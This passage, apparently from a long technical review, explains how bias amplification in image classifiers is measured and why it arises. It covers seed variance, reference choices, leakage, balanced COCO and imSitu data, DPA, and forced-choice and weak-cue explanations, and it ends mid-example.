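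For an ordinary COCO classifier, bias amplification still varied by 1.4 percentage points between the lowest and highest runs. That is about a third of the 4.0 points that the original paper reported in 2017 without a confidence interval. For one object, amplification varied by 33.3 points, which could happen if one answer out of three changed. The variation would probably be larger with different seeds.

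A single run can also mislead about whether a repair reduces bias. In one test on CIFAR-10S, a set of small pictures with an artificial skew, a repaired model had an amplification of 6.1% in one run, compared with 7.8% for an untreated model. Over 16 runs, the repaired model averaged 8.7% and the untreated one 7.4%, so the repair had made the bias worse. A single run could have misled in the same way in 14 of the team's 154 comparisons between repaired and untreated models.

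Wang and Russakovsky found a similar problem with CelebA. They trained three types of network five times each to predict whether a person has a big nose or is young. The networks ranked in the same order by average precision in all five runs, but the confidence intervals for gender-to-object amplification overlapped, so they could not tell which type amplified the bias most. When they varied how skewed the training data was, the differences were large enough to be reliable. Of 48 fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave results without error bars. In a survey by Qian and colleagues, only 11 of 32 papers had used several identical runs.

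Much of the randomness seems to come from the order in which a network receives its training examples. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) varied the order and the starting weights separately, with 50 runs for each condition. The difference in error rates between men and women varied as much when only the order changed as when both changed, and far less when only the starting weights changed. Overall accuracy was much more stable. The latest training examples had the strongest influence, and predictions for under-represented groups were the most volatile.

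These results are about error rates rather than amplification, and most come from census data, with CelebA as an additional test. But a bias score for a rare object also depends on a few predictions about a small group, so it is likely to be unstable too.

The number of training runs needed depends on the measure. For speech models, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimated that detecting a difference of 0.5 between two systems would take from one to 94 runs per system, depending on the measure and the groups compared. The paper describes 94 runs as "more than anyone will train", and its estimates are based on only six runs.

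### The data as the standard

Amplification is measured relative to a reference, and researchers choose different ones. The 2017 measure compares predictions with training labels, so it works on unlabelled images, provided they resemble the training images. If they contain more men with keyboards than the training images do, the measure counts the difference as amplification. Chance can also produce a difference. If an object appears with men 70% of the time, its score in a random sample of 40 pictures could easily be 0.63 or 0.77. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a study of compressed networks, therefore compares predictions with the true labels of the test images, which separates the model's effect from differences in the data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) also uses test labels, with the directional measure.

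The problem is worse for image generators because they have no true labels. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared the gender balance of generated pictures with that of the training pictures. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, average amplification fell to 0.68%, and they concluded that the generator mostly reproduced the bias in its data. Some of the apparent amplification had come from differences between the prompts and the training captions.

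The choice of reference can change the sign of the score. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on sentences that pair a pronoun with an occupation. The same pronoun choices scored 0.137 against a reference in which "he" and "she" are equally common for every occupation, 0.037 against pairings in Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US employment figures. Whether FitBERT amplifies bias therefore depends on a judgment about what its pronouns should match.

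Even with agreed counts, people can disagree about what an unbiased dataset looks like. Tokas and colleagues describe an employer who hires 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants. This is unbiased under the directional measure, because a quarter of each group gets the job, but biased under a measure based on equal numbers in every category. They consider the directional measure better suited to hiring, where equal numbers are unrealistic, and the equal-numbers measure better suited to cases like pictures of men and women indoors and outdoors.

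Using the data's own skew as the target separates two kinds of mistake that many fairness measures treat alike. Suppose 75% of the women in a set of pictures are painting, and two classifiers are always right about the men. One predicts painting for 65% of the women and the other for 85%. Both can have the same accuracy gap between women and men, but only the second exaggerates the existing link between women and painting. Amplification measures distinguish the two. They also don't conflict with accuracy, since a classifier that gets every label right has an amplification of zero.

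A classifier with zero amplification can still be unfair. As *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out, removing amplification only reduces a model's bias to the level in its training data. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of COMPAS, a system that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, but the share of people it wrongly classified as high-risk differed widely between two racial groups. They argue that amplification is best suited to tasks with known correct answers that a model should match. Object labels in photographs mostly meet that condition, but gender labels taken from captions meet it less well. Some of these gender labels are guesses based on the scene, and a classifier can copy those guesses without raising its measured amplification.

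## Gender information hidden in predictions and in combinations of objects

The counting measures miss unlabelled objects, and the versions described so far consider each labelled object separately. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) instead tested how well a second model could guess a person's gender from a classifier's predictions about objects.

### Guessing gender from a list of objects

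A list of objects that includes a tie and a skateboard probably describes a picture of a man. Wang and colleagues train a small neural network to guess the gender label from such a list, without access to the picture, and call the share of correct guesses leakage. They train and test the network on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The true labels also leak gender, so the useful quantity is how much more the classifier leaks than the labels do. Measuring this takes four steps. The figures are for an ordinary ResNet-50 that predicts COCO's objects but not gender.

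1. Train the second model on the true object labels. It guesses the gender correctly for 67.72% of the pictures.
2. Flip some of the true labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the classifier, which has an F1 of 53.75%. With these degraded labels, the second model is right 60.53% of the time.
3. Train a new copy of the second model on the classifier's outputs. It is right 70.46% of the time.
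4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3. The amplification is 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 percentage points.

The degraded labels simulate a classifier that makes as many mistakes as the real one, but at random. If the labels weren't degraded, a poor classifier could seem unbiased just because its errors had scrambled the gender information in its predictions.

Unlike the 2017 measure, leakage can be measured for classifiers without "man" or "woman" among their labels. The classifier from the 2017 study, which predicts gender along with the objects, had a higher amplification of 12.85 points.

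Random flips are only a rough substitute for a classifier's real mistakes. Suppose a classifier treats men and women alike, recognises ties and handbags well, and often misses cups. Because cups reveal little about gender, its predictions would keep more gender information than randomly flipped labels with the same F1, and it would get a positive score without any gender bias.

The measured leakage also depends on the second model, since a better one might find more gender information. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. When they varied the second model's size and the amount of its training data, the leakage from the classifier's outputs stayed between 68.5% and 71.0%.

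### Balancing every object

The team then removed pictures from the COCO training set until no object appeared much more often with one gender than with the other. They made three such sets, limiting the ratio to three to one, two to one and one to one. Because removing a picture to balance skis can unbalance backpacks, they went through the objects repeatedly until all of them met the limit. For the one-to-one set, however, the closest they could get was 1.08 to one.

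| Training set | Pictures | Leakage from true labels (%) | The same at the classifier's accuracy (%) | Leakage from the classifier (%) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22,826 | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| At most 3 to 1 | 17,474 | 62.00 | 57.50 | 67.78 | 10.28 |
| At most 2 to 1 | 15,473 | 56.77 | 54.72 | 64.45 | 9.73 |
| About 1 to 1 | 6,156 | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |

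Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels, but amplification barely changed. It rose from 9.93 to 10.37 points, which is within the uncertainty of about one point in the leakage figures. The pattern was the same in imSitu, where leakage from the labels fell from 68.26% to 53.99% while amplification went from 20.47 to 21.63 points.

Balancing did reduce leakage from the COCO classifier, from 70.46% to 63.22%, so gender was harder to predict from its outputs than before. But leakage from the labels fell by at least as much.

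Wang and colleagues blame cues that nobody labelled. They give a hypothetical example of a dataset with equal numbers of men and women cooking, in which many of the cooking pictures also show children. A classifier can learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the classifier will then predict cooking too often for women. Correcting this imbalance would require labelling the children first. The team didn't count children in either of the datasets they studied.

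Combinations of labelled objects are a less likely cause in this experiment. The second model received the whole list of objects for each picture, so it could have used combinations as well as single objects, but with the balanced labels it predicted gender correctly only 53.15% of the time. It may have failed to learn rare combinations from so few pictures, but common ones can't have revealed much about gender.

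### The effect of discarding pictures

The balanced COCO set has about a quarter of the original pictures, and the classifier trained on it was much worse, with an mAP of 48.2 instead of 58.2. With fewer examples of each object, a network may depend more on whatever else is in the picture. The loss of data could have raised amplification while the balancing lowered it, leaving the total unchanged.

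The less strict sets count against this explanation. The two-to-one set keeps 68% of the pictures, and the classifier's mAP drops by only two points. Leakage from its labels is 11 points lower than from the original labels, yet amplification is 9.73 points, almost the same as with the original set. Amplification also didn't fall with the balanced imSitu set, which keeps 60% of its pictures. A direct test would be to train a classifier on 6,156 pictures drawn at random from the original set, with its skews intact, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

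Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, compared two ways of balancing COCO's labelled objects: sub-sampling, which discards pictures, and over-sampling, which repeats some. The table gives their leakage scores for three networks and includes a set of pictures in which they replaced the people.

| Training set | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
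| Original | 13.4 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| Sub-sampled | 12.2 | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| Over-sampled | 9.7 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| Replaced people | 7.5 | 8.4 | 8.2 |

These scores are on a different scale from the earlier ones. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues don't degrade the true labels to match the classifier's accuracy, and they weight each correct guess by the second model's confidence. They also compare every classifier with the same test labels, so a classifier trained on balanced data should score lower even if it exaggerates the bias in its own training data as much as before.

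All three networks leaked more when the training set was balanced by sub-sampling than by over-sampling, even though sub-sampling also made them less accurate, which would normally reduce leakage. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety makes a network rely more on the features that remain. So discarding pictures probably hid some of the benefit of balancing in the earlier experiment, though the results from the two-to-one set suggest that it didn't hide much.

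### Raw scores and yes-or-no labels

A more serious problem is that the second model received yes-or-no values for the true labels but raw scores for the classifier's outputs. The sigmoid function would normally turn these scores into probabilities.

Raw scores contain much more information. Two pictures without a tie have the same true label for "tie", but a classifier might score a man in a shirt −2 and a woman in a dress −6. Both scores mean "no" at the usual threshold, but the second model can use the difference to guess the person's gender. A classifier could therefore get every yes-or-no answer right and still have positive amplification.

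The difference between −2 and −6 is still evidence that the network associates ties with men, and it could affect the answers at a lower threshold. But because of such differences, the 10.37 points don't measure how skewed the reported objects are.

Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, calculated leakage from predicted labels instead of raw scores. They used 20,792 imSitu pictures of 200 activities and classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with text from the internet. Amplification was 8.68 points for a classifier trained on CLIP's features and 7.12 points for CLIP without any training on imSitu, so raw scores are not the only source of amplification. Both values are less than half the 20.47 points Wang and colleagues found on imSitu, but the use of labels instead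 of raw scores may not be the reason, because the networks and the choice of pictures also differ. Tong and colleagues also didn't balance the activities.

Tokas and colleagues calculated leakage on balanced data as a comparison for their own measure. Their balanced COCO selection also has 6,156 pictures, but only 12 objects. Amplification was close to zero, at 0.0006 for the vision transformer and 0.0012 for VGG16. On a balanced imSitu selection with 205 activities, none of the nine networks scored above 0.007.

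Tokas and colleagues score the second model by the inverse of its cross-entropy, a penalty that depends on how confident each guess is, instead of by the share of correct guesses. If the second model were equally confident about every picture and its confidence matched its accuracy, a rise from 52.85% to 63.22% correct would be roughly 0.07 on this scale, more than fifty times what they found for COCO. The shorter list of objects and the form of the outputs that the second model received could each explain part of the gap.

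There is therefore good evidence that a network's raw scores still contain gender information after balancing. It is much less certain whether the objects it predicts are still more skewed than its balanced labels.

### Replacing the people

Wang and colleagues got some idea of where the extra gender information comes from by blacking out parts of the COCO pictures. Covering the faces hardly changed amplification, which went from 9.93 to 9.29 points. Covering each person's whole outline, including the body, hair and clothes, lowered it to 5.96, a drop of about 40% from the original level. Covering a box around each person lowered it to 5.29. The outlines also covered any children, so this test can't separate the children's effect on amplification from that of the adults whose gender the second model was guessing.

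Hirota, Andrews and colleagues came closer to testing the hypothetical case of the children. They erased the largest person in each training picture, and the second largest if that person also took up a lot of space. They then used an image generator to paint in a man in one copy and a woman in another. Everything else stayed the same, so a small child in the background would appear once with a man and once with a woman. This balances the whole background across genders, including anything unlabelled. For each gender they generated 30 versions and kept the one that best matched the prompt and the original objects and colours.

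Classifiers trained on these pictures had the lowest leakage in the table. The ResNet-50 scored 7.5, compared with 9.7 after over-sampling, and its mAP of 66.0 was almost as high as the original 66.4. The lower leakage fits the idea that unlabelled cues matter, but the pictures also differ from the originals in other ways, since the painted people wear different clothes and may hold different things. The remaining leakage could come from the people themselves, because a generator can still paint men and women differently.

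The same study also accidentally created a new unlabelled cue. When the team added the painted pictures to the originals instead of replacing them, most of the painted people were women, because most of the original people were men, so traces of the image generator became a sign of "woman". The team checked this by repainting a random body part in each test picture, without changing anyone's gender. The ResNet-50 predicted 3.7 men for every woman in the untouched test pictures but only 1.5 in the repainted ones. The true ratio was 2.3 in both. For a network trained only on painted pictures, the predicted ratio barely changed, from 1.9 to 1.8.

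### Giving both second models the same input

Leakage is a single number, so it doesn't separate gender-to-object errors from object-to-gender errors. Tokas and colleagues propose DPA, a measure that separates the two and avoids the mismatch between raw scores and labels.

For object-to-gender errors, they train two second models that both receive the true object labels. One learns to guess the true gender and the other learns to guess the gender that the classifier predicted. If the classifier relies heavily on objects, its predictions will be easier to guess from the objects than the true genders are. For gender-to-object errors, both second models receive the true gender, and they guess the true objects and the predicted objects. As in the original procedure, the team first flips true labels at random to match the classifier's accuracy. The score is

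DPA = (M − D) ÷ (M + D)

where D is how well a second model guesses the true labels and M is how well one guesses the classifier's predictions. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that the classifier has weakened the link. Dividing by the sum gives more weight to increases that start from a low level. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 scores 0.06. Tokas and colleagues argue that adding bias to nearly unbiased data is worse than adding the same amount to data that was already very biased.

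On the balanced COCO selection, where the counting measures had stayed at zero, the object-to-gender version of DPA rose from 0.023 on whole pictures to 0.104 when a box covered the person. In a more controlled test, the team used equal numbers of pictures of men and women with and without a sink, and changed one pixel in some of them to reveal whether there was a sink. The changed pixel appeared more often with men in the sink pictures and more often with women in the others. A VGG16 network learned to use the pixel, and was at least 15 points more accurate on test pictures that had it than on those that didn't. As the team increased the difference in how often the pixel appeared with men and with women, DPA rose from 0.083 to 0.138, while leakage amplification and the directional counting measure stayed at zero.

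DPA seems better at comparing versions of one network than at comparing different networks. On whole pictures from the balanced selection, VGG16 drew 63% of its gender prediction from pixels outside the person, compared with 46% for the vision transformer. But VGG16 had the lower DPA score, 0.002 compared with 0.023. The comparison worked better on balanced imSitu data, where, for gender-to-activity errors, DPA ranked nine networks in the same order as a separate test of how strongly the idea of gender influenced their predictions.

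DPA doesn't give a value for each object, so an increase for cooking and a decrease for gardening can cancel out. It also can't remove the effect of a small training set, although comparing covered and uncovered versions of the same pictures keeps the size of the set constant.

Leakage in captions has its own mismatch, because people use more varied words than captioning models do. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* introduced LIC, the caption version of leakage, which *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) also uses. To make the vocabularies match, LIC replaces every word in the human captions that the model never uses with a marker for "unknown", which can remove real information about gender. Nair and colleagues instead substitute the closest word that the model uses, such as "chair" for "seat".

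Their measure, DBAC, is a directional version of leakage for captions. They tested the part that measures bias in human captions on a small set where beds, frisbees and umbrellas each appeared equally often with men and women, but the verbs did not. In the bed captions, for example, men were more often lying and women more often sitting. As the verb imbalance grew from 30:20 to 45:5, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.89, while measures based only on gender and objects stayed at 0.50, which means no bias. The direction also matters. When the researchers covered people with boxes, LIC for the captioning model BLIP fell from 11.3 to 0.1, even though BLIP's gender words depended more on the surroundings. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* itself warns that a model with a LIC of zero may still be biased.

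### Balanced corners and unbalanced pairs

Combinations of labels can have their own skews, as in the imSitu pictures of people unloading things indoors. To measure how classifiers change these skews, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang extended the counting measures from single objects to every combination that occurs in the data.

They demonstrated the problem with MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They randomly split the ten digits into two equal groups and turned some corner pixels white. The classifier had to predict the group and which of three corners were white. Each corner was white equally often in both groups, but some pairs of corners were white together more often in one group than in the other. An invented example with two corners shows how this is possible.

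| White corners | Group A | Group B | Share in group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Top left only | 10 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Bottom left only | 10 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |

The top left and bottom left corners are each white in 50 pictures from each group. Each corner has a bias score of 0.5, but the pair has a score of 0.80. In the real experiment, this pair's score rose from 0.80 in the training data to 0.92 in the predictions, and another pair's score rose from 0.80 to 0.99. The measures for single corners were zero.

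The new measure is

multi-attribute amplification = (1 ÷ number of combinations) × Σ |b̃(m, g) − b*(m, g)|

Here m is a single object or a combination such as "dog, pizza, couch". The bias scores b* and b̃ and the rule for which pairs to include are the same as in the 2017 measure. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so rises and falls in the scores don't cancel out. In another of the MNIST classifiers, the score for one corner rose by 0.61 and the score for another fell by 0.60, so the signed average was about zero.

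A directional version was also meant to keep the correction for base rates, but Tokas and colleagues point out that taking absolute values removes it. Each term of the sum is y × |Δ| + (1 − y) × |−Δ|, which equals |Δ| whether y is 0 or 1. The result can't be negative, so it can't show that a classifier has reduced a bias.

### Most of the change was a reduction

For the main test, the researchers balanced COCO by repeating pictures until each of 52 objects had a bias score between 0.475 and 0.525. They did the same for imSitu's activities and locations. For CelebA, they balanced facial attributes across three hair colours instead of two genders. The table shows the undirected measure, multiplied by 100, in both signed and unsigned form.

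| Dataset | Single labels, signed | Single labels, absolute | With combinations, signed | With combinations, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | −1.9 | 5.5 | −16.3 | 21.9 |
| imSitu | 0.3 | 1.3 | −2.4 | 9.4 |
| CelebA | 0.6 | 27.4 | −8.4 | 23.1 |

On COCO, the absolute score is four times as high with combinations as without them. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang conclude that measures limited to single objects probably understate bias amplification. On CelebA, however, the score is slightly lower with combinations.

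The average change on COCO is 21.9 without signs and −16.3 with them, so increases must account for (21.9 − 16.3) ÷ 2 = 2.8 points and decreases for the other 19.1. Almost nine tenths of the measured "amplification" therefore comes from skews that were smaller in the predictions than in the training data, or that had reversed. This means the 21.9 is not evidence that the classifier strengthened the skews in its data. A reversal can still be a problem, for instance if a classifier calls nearly everyone with a certain set of objects a woman when most were men.

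### Rare combinations

Unsigned scores also add up chance differences, which are large for combinations that appear in only a few pictures. Suppose 70% of all the people who could be photographed with a certain combination of objects are men. The following figures, which are calculated from the binomial formula and don't come from a study, give the average distance between the share of men in a random sample of such pictures and the true share of 0.7.

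| Pictures with the combination | Average distance from 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |

For ten pictures, the exact value is 0.112, and the usual normal approximation gives 0.116. If the training score also comes from only ten pictures, both scores vary by chance, and the average distance between them is about 0.16. This means that even a classifier with no bias would show an average difference of about 16 points on the scale of the previous table.

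Chance can also explain why so many of the COCO scores fell. If a combination is equally common with men and women but appears in only three training pictures, it can't score 0.5, because one gender must be ahead by two to one or three to none. The measure uses the share of whichever gender is ahead, which averages 0.75. That gender's expected share in new pictures is only 0.5, so the score falls by an average of 25 points, even for a perfect classifier.

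The combinations with the largest changes on COCO seem to be of this kind. "Bus, banana", "dog, pizza, couch", and a set of six kitchen items (bottle, cup, cake, dining table, microwave and refrigerator) each changed by 100 points. Under the formula, this requires every training picture with the combination to have one gender and every prediction to have the other, which seems very unlikely for more than a handful of pictures. The largest change for a single object was 14.6 points, for buses.

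Repeating pictures makes the problem harder to see. If the balancing procedure copies one photograph of a woman with a bus and a banana 20 times, the combination appears to have 20 examples, but they contain no more information than one. The published margin of error for the 21.9, only ±0.2, doesn't reveal the problem either, because it measures the variation between five training runs on the same data. It doesn't include chance differences between the training and test pictures, which are the same in every run.

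It is unknown how much of the 21.9 is due to chance. Calculating the measure with the test pictures' true labels instead of the predictions could show this, because any change would then come from the pictures and not from the classifier. Leaving out combinations with fewer than, say, 100 different pictures would reduce the effect of chance, but it would also exclude most large combinations.

### Larger people have more influence

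Object-to-gender and gender-to-object scores aren't comparable, as Wang and Russakovsky warned. For balanced COCO with combinations included, the absolute object-to-gender score was 22.2 and the gender-to-object score was 0.3. The gender-to-object score is based on how often an object or combination appears among all pictures of women or men. If a combination appears in one picture in a thousand, missing it completely changes that rate by only 0.1 points. The object-to-gender score is based on the share of men among the pictures with the combination, which can change by up to 100 points.

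Comparisons within one direction are more useful. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang grouped COCO pictures by the size of the box around the person and calculated gender-to-object amplification for each group. Amplification was higher in pictures with larger people, with a correlation of 0.89 for single objects and 0.94 with combinations, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

Their explanation is that a network can't let gender influence its object predictions if it can't recognise the gender. A distant skier in padded clothing takes up only a few dozen pixels, while someone at a kitchen table may fill half the picture. A test with MNIST supports this. When the researchers blurred the digits to make the group hard to recognise, the group's influence on the corner predictions fell from 8.9 ± 5.3 to zero, and the corners' influence on the group predictions rose from 0.3 to 1.3. Wang and Russakovsky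 got a similar result when they covered the people in images.

The correlation measures how consistent the trend is, not how steep. Size may not be the only cause, because pictures of people who appear large differ in other ways from pictures of people who appear small. Close-ups contain more cups, ties and phones, while distant views contain more skis, kites and surfboards. Enlarging or shrinking the person within the same picture would separate the effect of size from that of the scene.

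## Why training can make a skew larger than it was in the data

Part of the increase arises because the classifier must give a single answer for each picture. Suppose women make up 66% of the people in a set of cooking pictures. The person's gender is unclear in 40% of the pictures, and the share of women is the same in the clear and unclear ones. A classifier that labels the clear pictures correctly and labels all the unclear ones "woman", the likelier answer, will label about 80% of the people as women (0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 = 0.796). If it reported probabilities instead, it would give each unclear picture a 0.66 probability of showing a woman, and the average across all the pictures would stay at 66%.

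Training pushes the average probability of "woman" in cooking pictures towards the true share of women in them. If a feature equals 1 in every cooking picture and 0 in all others, its weight stops changing only when the errors (the true answer minus the probability) add up to zero over the cooking pictures. The average probability then equals the true share. This applies only to probabilities on the training pictures, not to new pictures or to the final answers.

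The increase equals the share of unclear pictures times the minority's share, here 0.4 × 0.34, or almost 14 points. Forced choices alone could explain the rise from 67% to 84% for cooking in imSitu only if about half of the pictures were unclear.

Always answering "woman" is also the most accurate policy for the unclear pictures, since it is right 66% of the time. If the classifier instead answered "woman" at random 66% of the time and "man" the other 34%, the total would stay at 66% women, but only 55% of its answers would be right (0.66² + 0.34²).

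Changing the threshold can also change the total. If every unclear picture had a 0.66 probability of showing a woman, any threshold above that would label them all as men and leave only 40% labeled as women. Real probabilities vary, so an intermediate threshold can restore the true share, as it did for COCO's surplus of men.

### Weak evidence against a strong skew

Most pictures give at least some evidence of gender, but the stronger the skew in the data, the more evidence it takes to outweigh it. If women outnumber men by two to one among people cooking, the visible cues have to favour "man" by more than two to one before "man" becomes the likelier answer. If the ratio is nine to one, the cues have to favour "man" by more than nine to one.

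Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated how much the best possible classifier over-predicts the commoner of two answers. They assume that each feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both classes, and that the features are independent within each class. The over-prediction is

1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), with β = −log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ D

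Here p is the true share of the commoner answer, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. D is the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured in units of the spread within a class, so a small D means that the classes are hard to tell apart. For a true share of 66%, the formula gives these results:

| Distance D between the classes | Share that gets the commoner answer |
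|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 67% |

With D fixed at 1, the over-prediction rises from 7.5 points for a true share of 60% to 14 points for 80%, then falls to 9 points for 90%, where the maximum possible is 10. The rise could help explain why imSitu's more skewed verbs had above-average amplification.

The formula works fairly well on some real data. In medical records on diabetes, the more common answer was correct for 66% of the patients and D was 1.15. The formula predicts an excess of 9 points, and a trained classifier had an excess of 8. Leino and colleagues point out that removing this kind of amplification always makes the classifier less accurate.

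### Forced choices on real photographs

Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, separated the effect of forced choices from other causes of amplification on imSitu. They calculated an amplification of 0.032 from the classifier's probabilities and 0.097 from its top answers. They then adjusted the probabilities so that the gender ratio for each activity stayed close to the ratio in the training data. This reduced amplification to −0.005 in the probabilities, but only to 0.067 in the top answers.

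In this experiment, about two thirds of the amplification came from making the classifier pick one answer. That can't explain the remaining amplification of 0.032, which was in the probabilities themselves. Jia and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a network learns its training pictures so closely that it does worse on new ones. The probabilities became more extreme as their classifier overfitted, but they did not test this explanation separately.

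Experiments on CelebA provide more evidence that pictures the classifier is unsure about contribute to amplification. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh removed up to 99.5% of a network's weights by setting them to zero, which reduces the computation needed to run it. Accuracy hardly changed, but the share of uncertain predictions (probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9) roughly doubled, and amplification increased, mostly in networks with more than 95% of their weights removed. Adjusting one threshold per facial attribute, without using gender or age, almost eliminated amplification in networks with up to 90% removed.

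The researchers also replaced the answers for the 10% of cases the full network was least certain about. Average amplification in the smallest network fell by 35%, whereas replacing a random 10% should lower it by only about 10%. Some cases were uncertain because the evidence was missing from the image. Annotators had labelled neckties on whole photographs, but the network received versions cropped to the face, which often cut off the tie. "Wearing Necktie" was among the attributes with the most amplification in relation to age.

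A network can roughly reproduce the proportions in its training labels instead of always picking the likelier answer, as the forced-choice calculation assumes it will. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They labelled the pictures "animal" or "object" but deliberately mislabelled 30% of the cats as "object". They then trained a network until it reproduced every training label, including the false ones. A network that always picked the likelier answer would call every new cat an animal, but this one called roughly 30% of them objects. Its answers for other animals hardly changed.

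The network seems to copy labels from similar training pictures, so its predictions contain those labels in similar proportions. Nakkiran and Bansal proved that this happens in a simpler method, which gives each new picture the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set. A gender classifier that fitted its training labels this closely might add little to their skew, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that overfitting causes amplification. But the experiment did not include gender, and a clear picture of a cat with a random false label poses a different problem from a blurred picture of a person.

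Forced choice has the most direct support from photographs of people. The evidence for other causes comes mainly from photographs with artificial groups, labels other than gender, and simplified mathematical models.

### A task with a known skew

Real datasets make it hard to change one thing at a time. For *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues designed a task in which they could set the skew. They used Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They randomly labelled half of each dataset's classes positive and the other half negative, and trained networks to tell the two apart. To create two groups, they inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative, and left the rest unchanged. A network can easily tell whether an image is inverted. In a preliminary test,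 one was right for 100% of Fashion MNIST images and 96% of CIFAR-100 images.

A number ε between 0 and 0.5 sets the skew. The researchers inverted 0.5 − ε of the positive images and 0.5 + ε of the negative ones. With ε = 0.3, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. With ε = 0, inversion is unrelated to the class, and with ε = 0.5, the class can be predicted perfectly from inversion alone.

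Amplification was measured with the group-to-class version of the directional measure, which corresponds to gender-to-object errors. A network that recognised only inversion would classify every inverted image as negative. With ε = 0.3, it would be wrong for 20% of them, giving an amplification of 0.20. A network that recognised every class correctly would score zero.

**Strength of the skew.** Amplification was zero when the data had no skew (ε = 0). It was positive at every intermediate skew and generally increased until the skew was almost complete. On Fashion MNIST, it returned to zero when the skew was complete (ε = 0.5). On CIFAR-100, it peaked at a lower skew and became negative at ε = 0.5, probably because the network couldn't always tell whether an image was inverted.

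**Size of the network.** On CIFAR-100, the team varied the number of layers from 8 to 110 and the width of the first layer from 4 to 64 channels. Both small and large networks amplified the skew more than medium-sized ones. The suggested explanation is that a small network can't learn the classes well and relies on inversion, while a large one has the capacity to learn both cues and uses inversion to make its predictions more confident. Overconfidence and amplification rose together only in the larger networks. In the smaller ones, amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

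Accuracy rose steadily with depth and width, so a more accurate network didn't always amplify the skew less. Accuracy was highest with a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.00019, while amplification was lowest with 0.00052.

**Amount of data.** The team trained networks on between 10% and 100% of the images, with the same number of weight updates each time. Accuracy always improved with more data, but amplification was low for very small training sets, higher for medium ones, and lower again for large ones. With very few images, a network may pick up accidental patterns and never learn the real skew. Discarding images to balance a dataset could therefore raise or lower amplification, depending on how many are left.

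With ε = 0.3, amplification was highest early in training, fell as accuracy improved, and rose slightly near the end. The network quickly became accurate on images with the usual pairing of class and group, but its accuracy on images with the unusual pairing started very low and improved slowly.

### Which cue is easier to recognise

Hall and colleagues thought that amplification peaked early because whether an image was inverted was easier to learn than its class. A network can reduce its errors quickly by using the easy cue, and it needs the harder one only for images it would misclassify with the easy cue alone.

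To test this, they swapped the two roles, so that the network had to predict whether an image was inverted and the kind of object became the group. The skew was the same as before, but early in training the network weakened it instead of amplifying it. Most of this weakening disappeared once the network had also learned to use the objects.

A second test changed the difficulty gradually. The researchers laid two CIFAR-10 pictures over each other, one showing the class and the other the group:

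mixed image = η × group picture + (1 − η) × class picture

With η = 0.2, an image might show a clear aeroplane (the class picture) with a faint bird (the group picture) over it. With η = 0.8, the bird is clear and the aeroplane is faint. The networks weakened the skew when the group picture was faint. Amplification increased steadily beyond η = 0.5 and became positive at higher values, meaning that the networks strengthened the skew.

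If the finding carries over to ordinary photographs, a classifier should be more likely to use gender to predict a small fork than to predict a large oven, and more likely to use a large oven to predict gender when the person is small and distant. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang found higher gender-to-object amplification for larger people in COCO, which fits this prediction. However, Hall and colleagues tested only two classes and two groups, and the groups were artificial even in the tests that used real photographs.

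### Many weak cues

Forcing a classifier to choose one answer strengthens an existing skew. Leino and colleagues also describe how a classifier can over-predict one of two answers even when both are equally common.

Suppose a classifier has to tell women from men using twenty background cues, each of which appears in 55% of pictures of women and 45% of pictures of men. The correct weight for each cue is about 0.4, so the classifier adds 0.4 for each cue present, subtracts 4, and labels the picture "woman" if the score is positive. A typical picture of a woman contains 11 of the cues and scores 11 × 0.4 − 4 = 0.4. A typical picture of a man contains 9 and scores 9 × 0.4 − 4 = −0.4, so the classifier labels both correctly.

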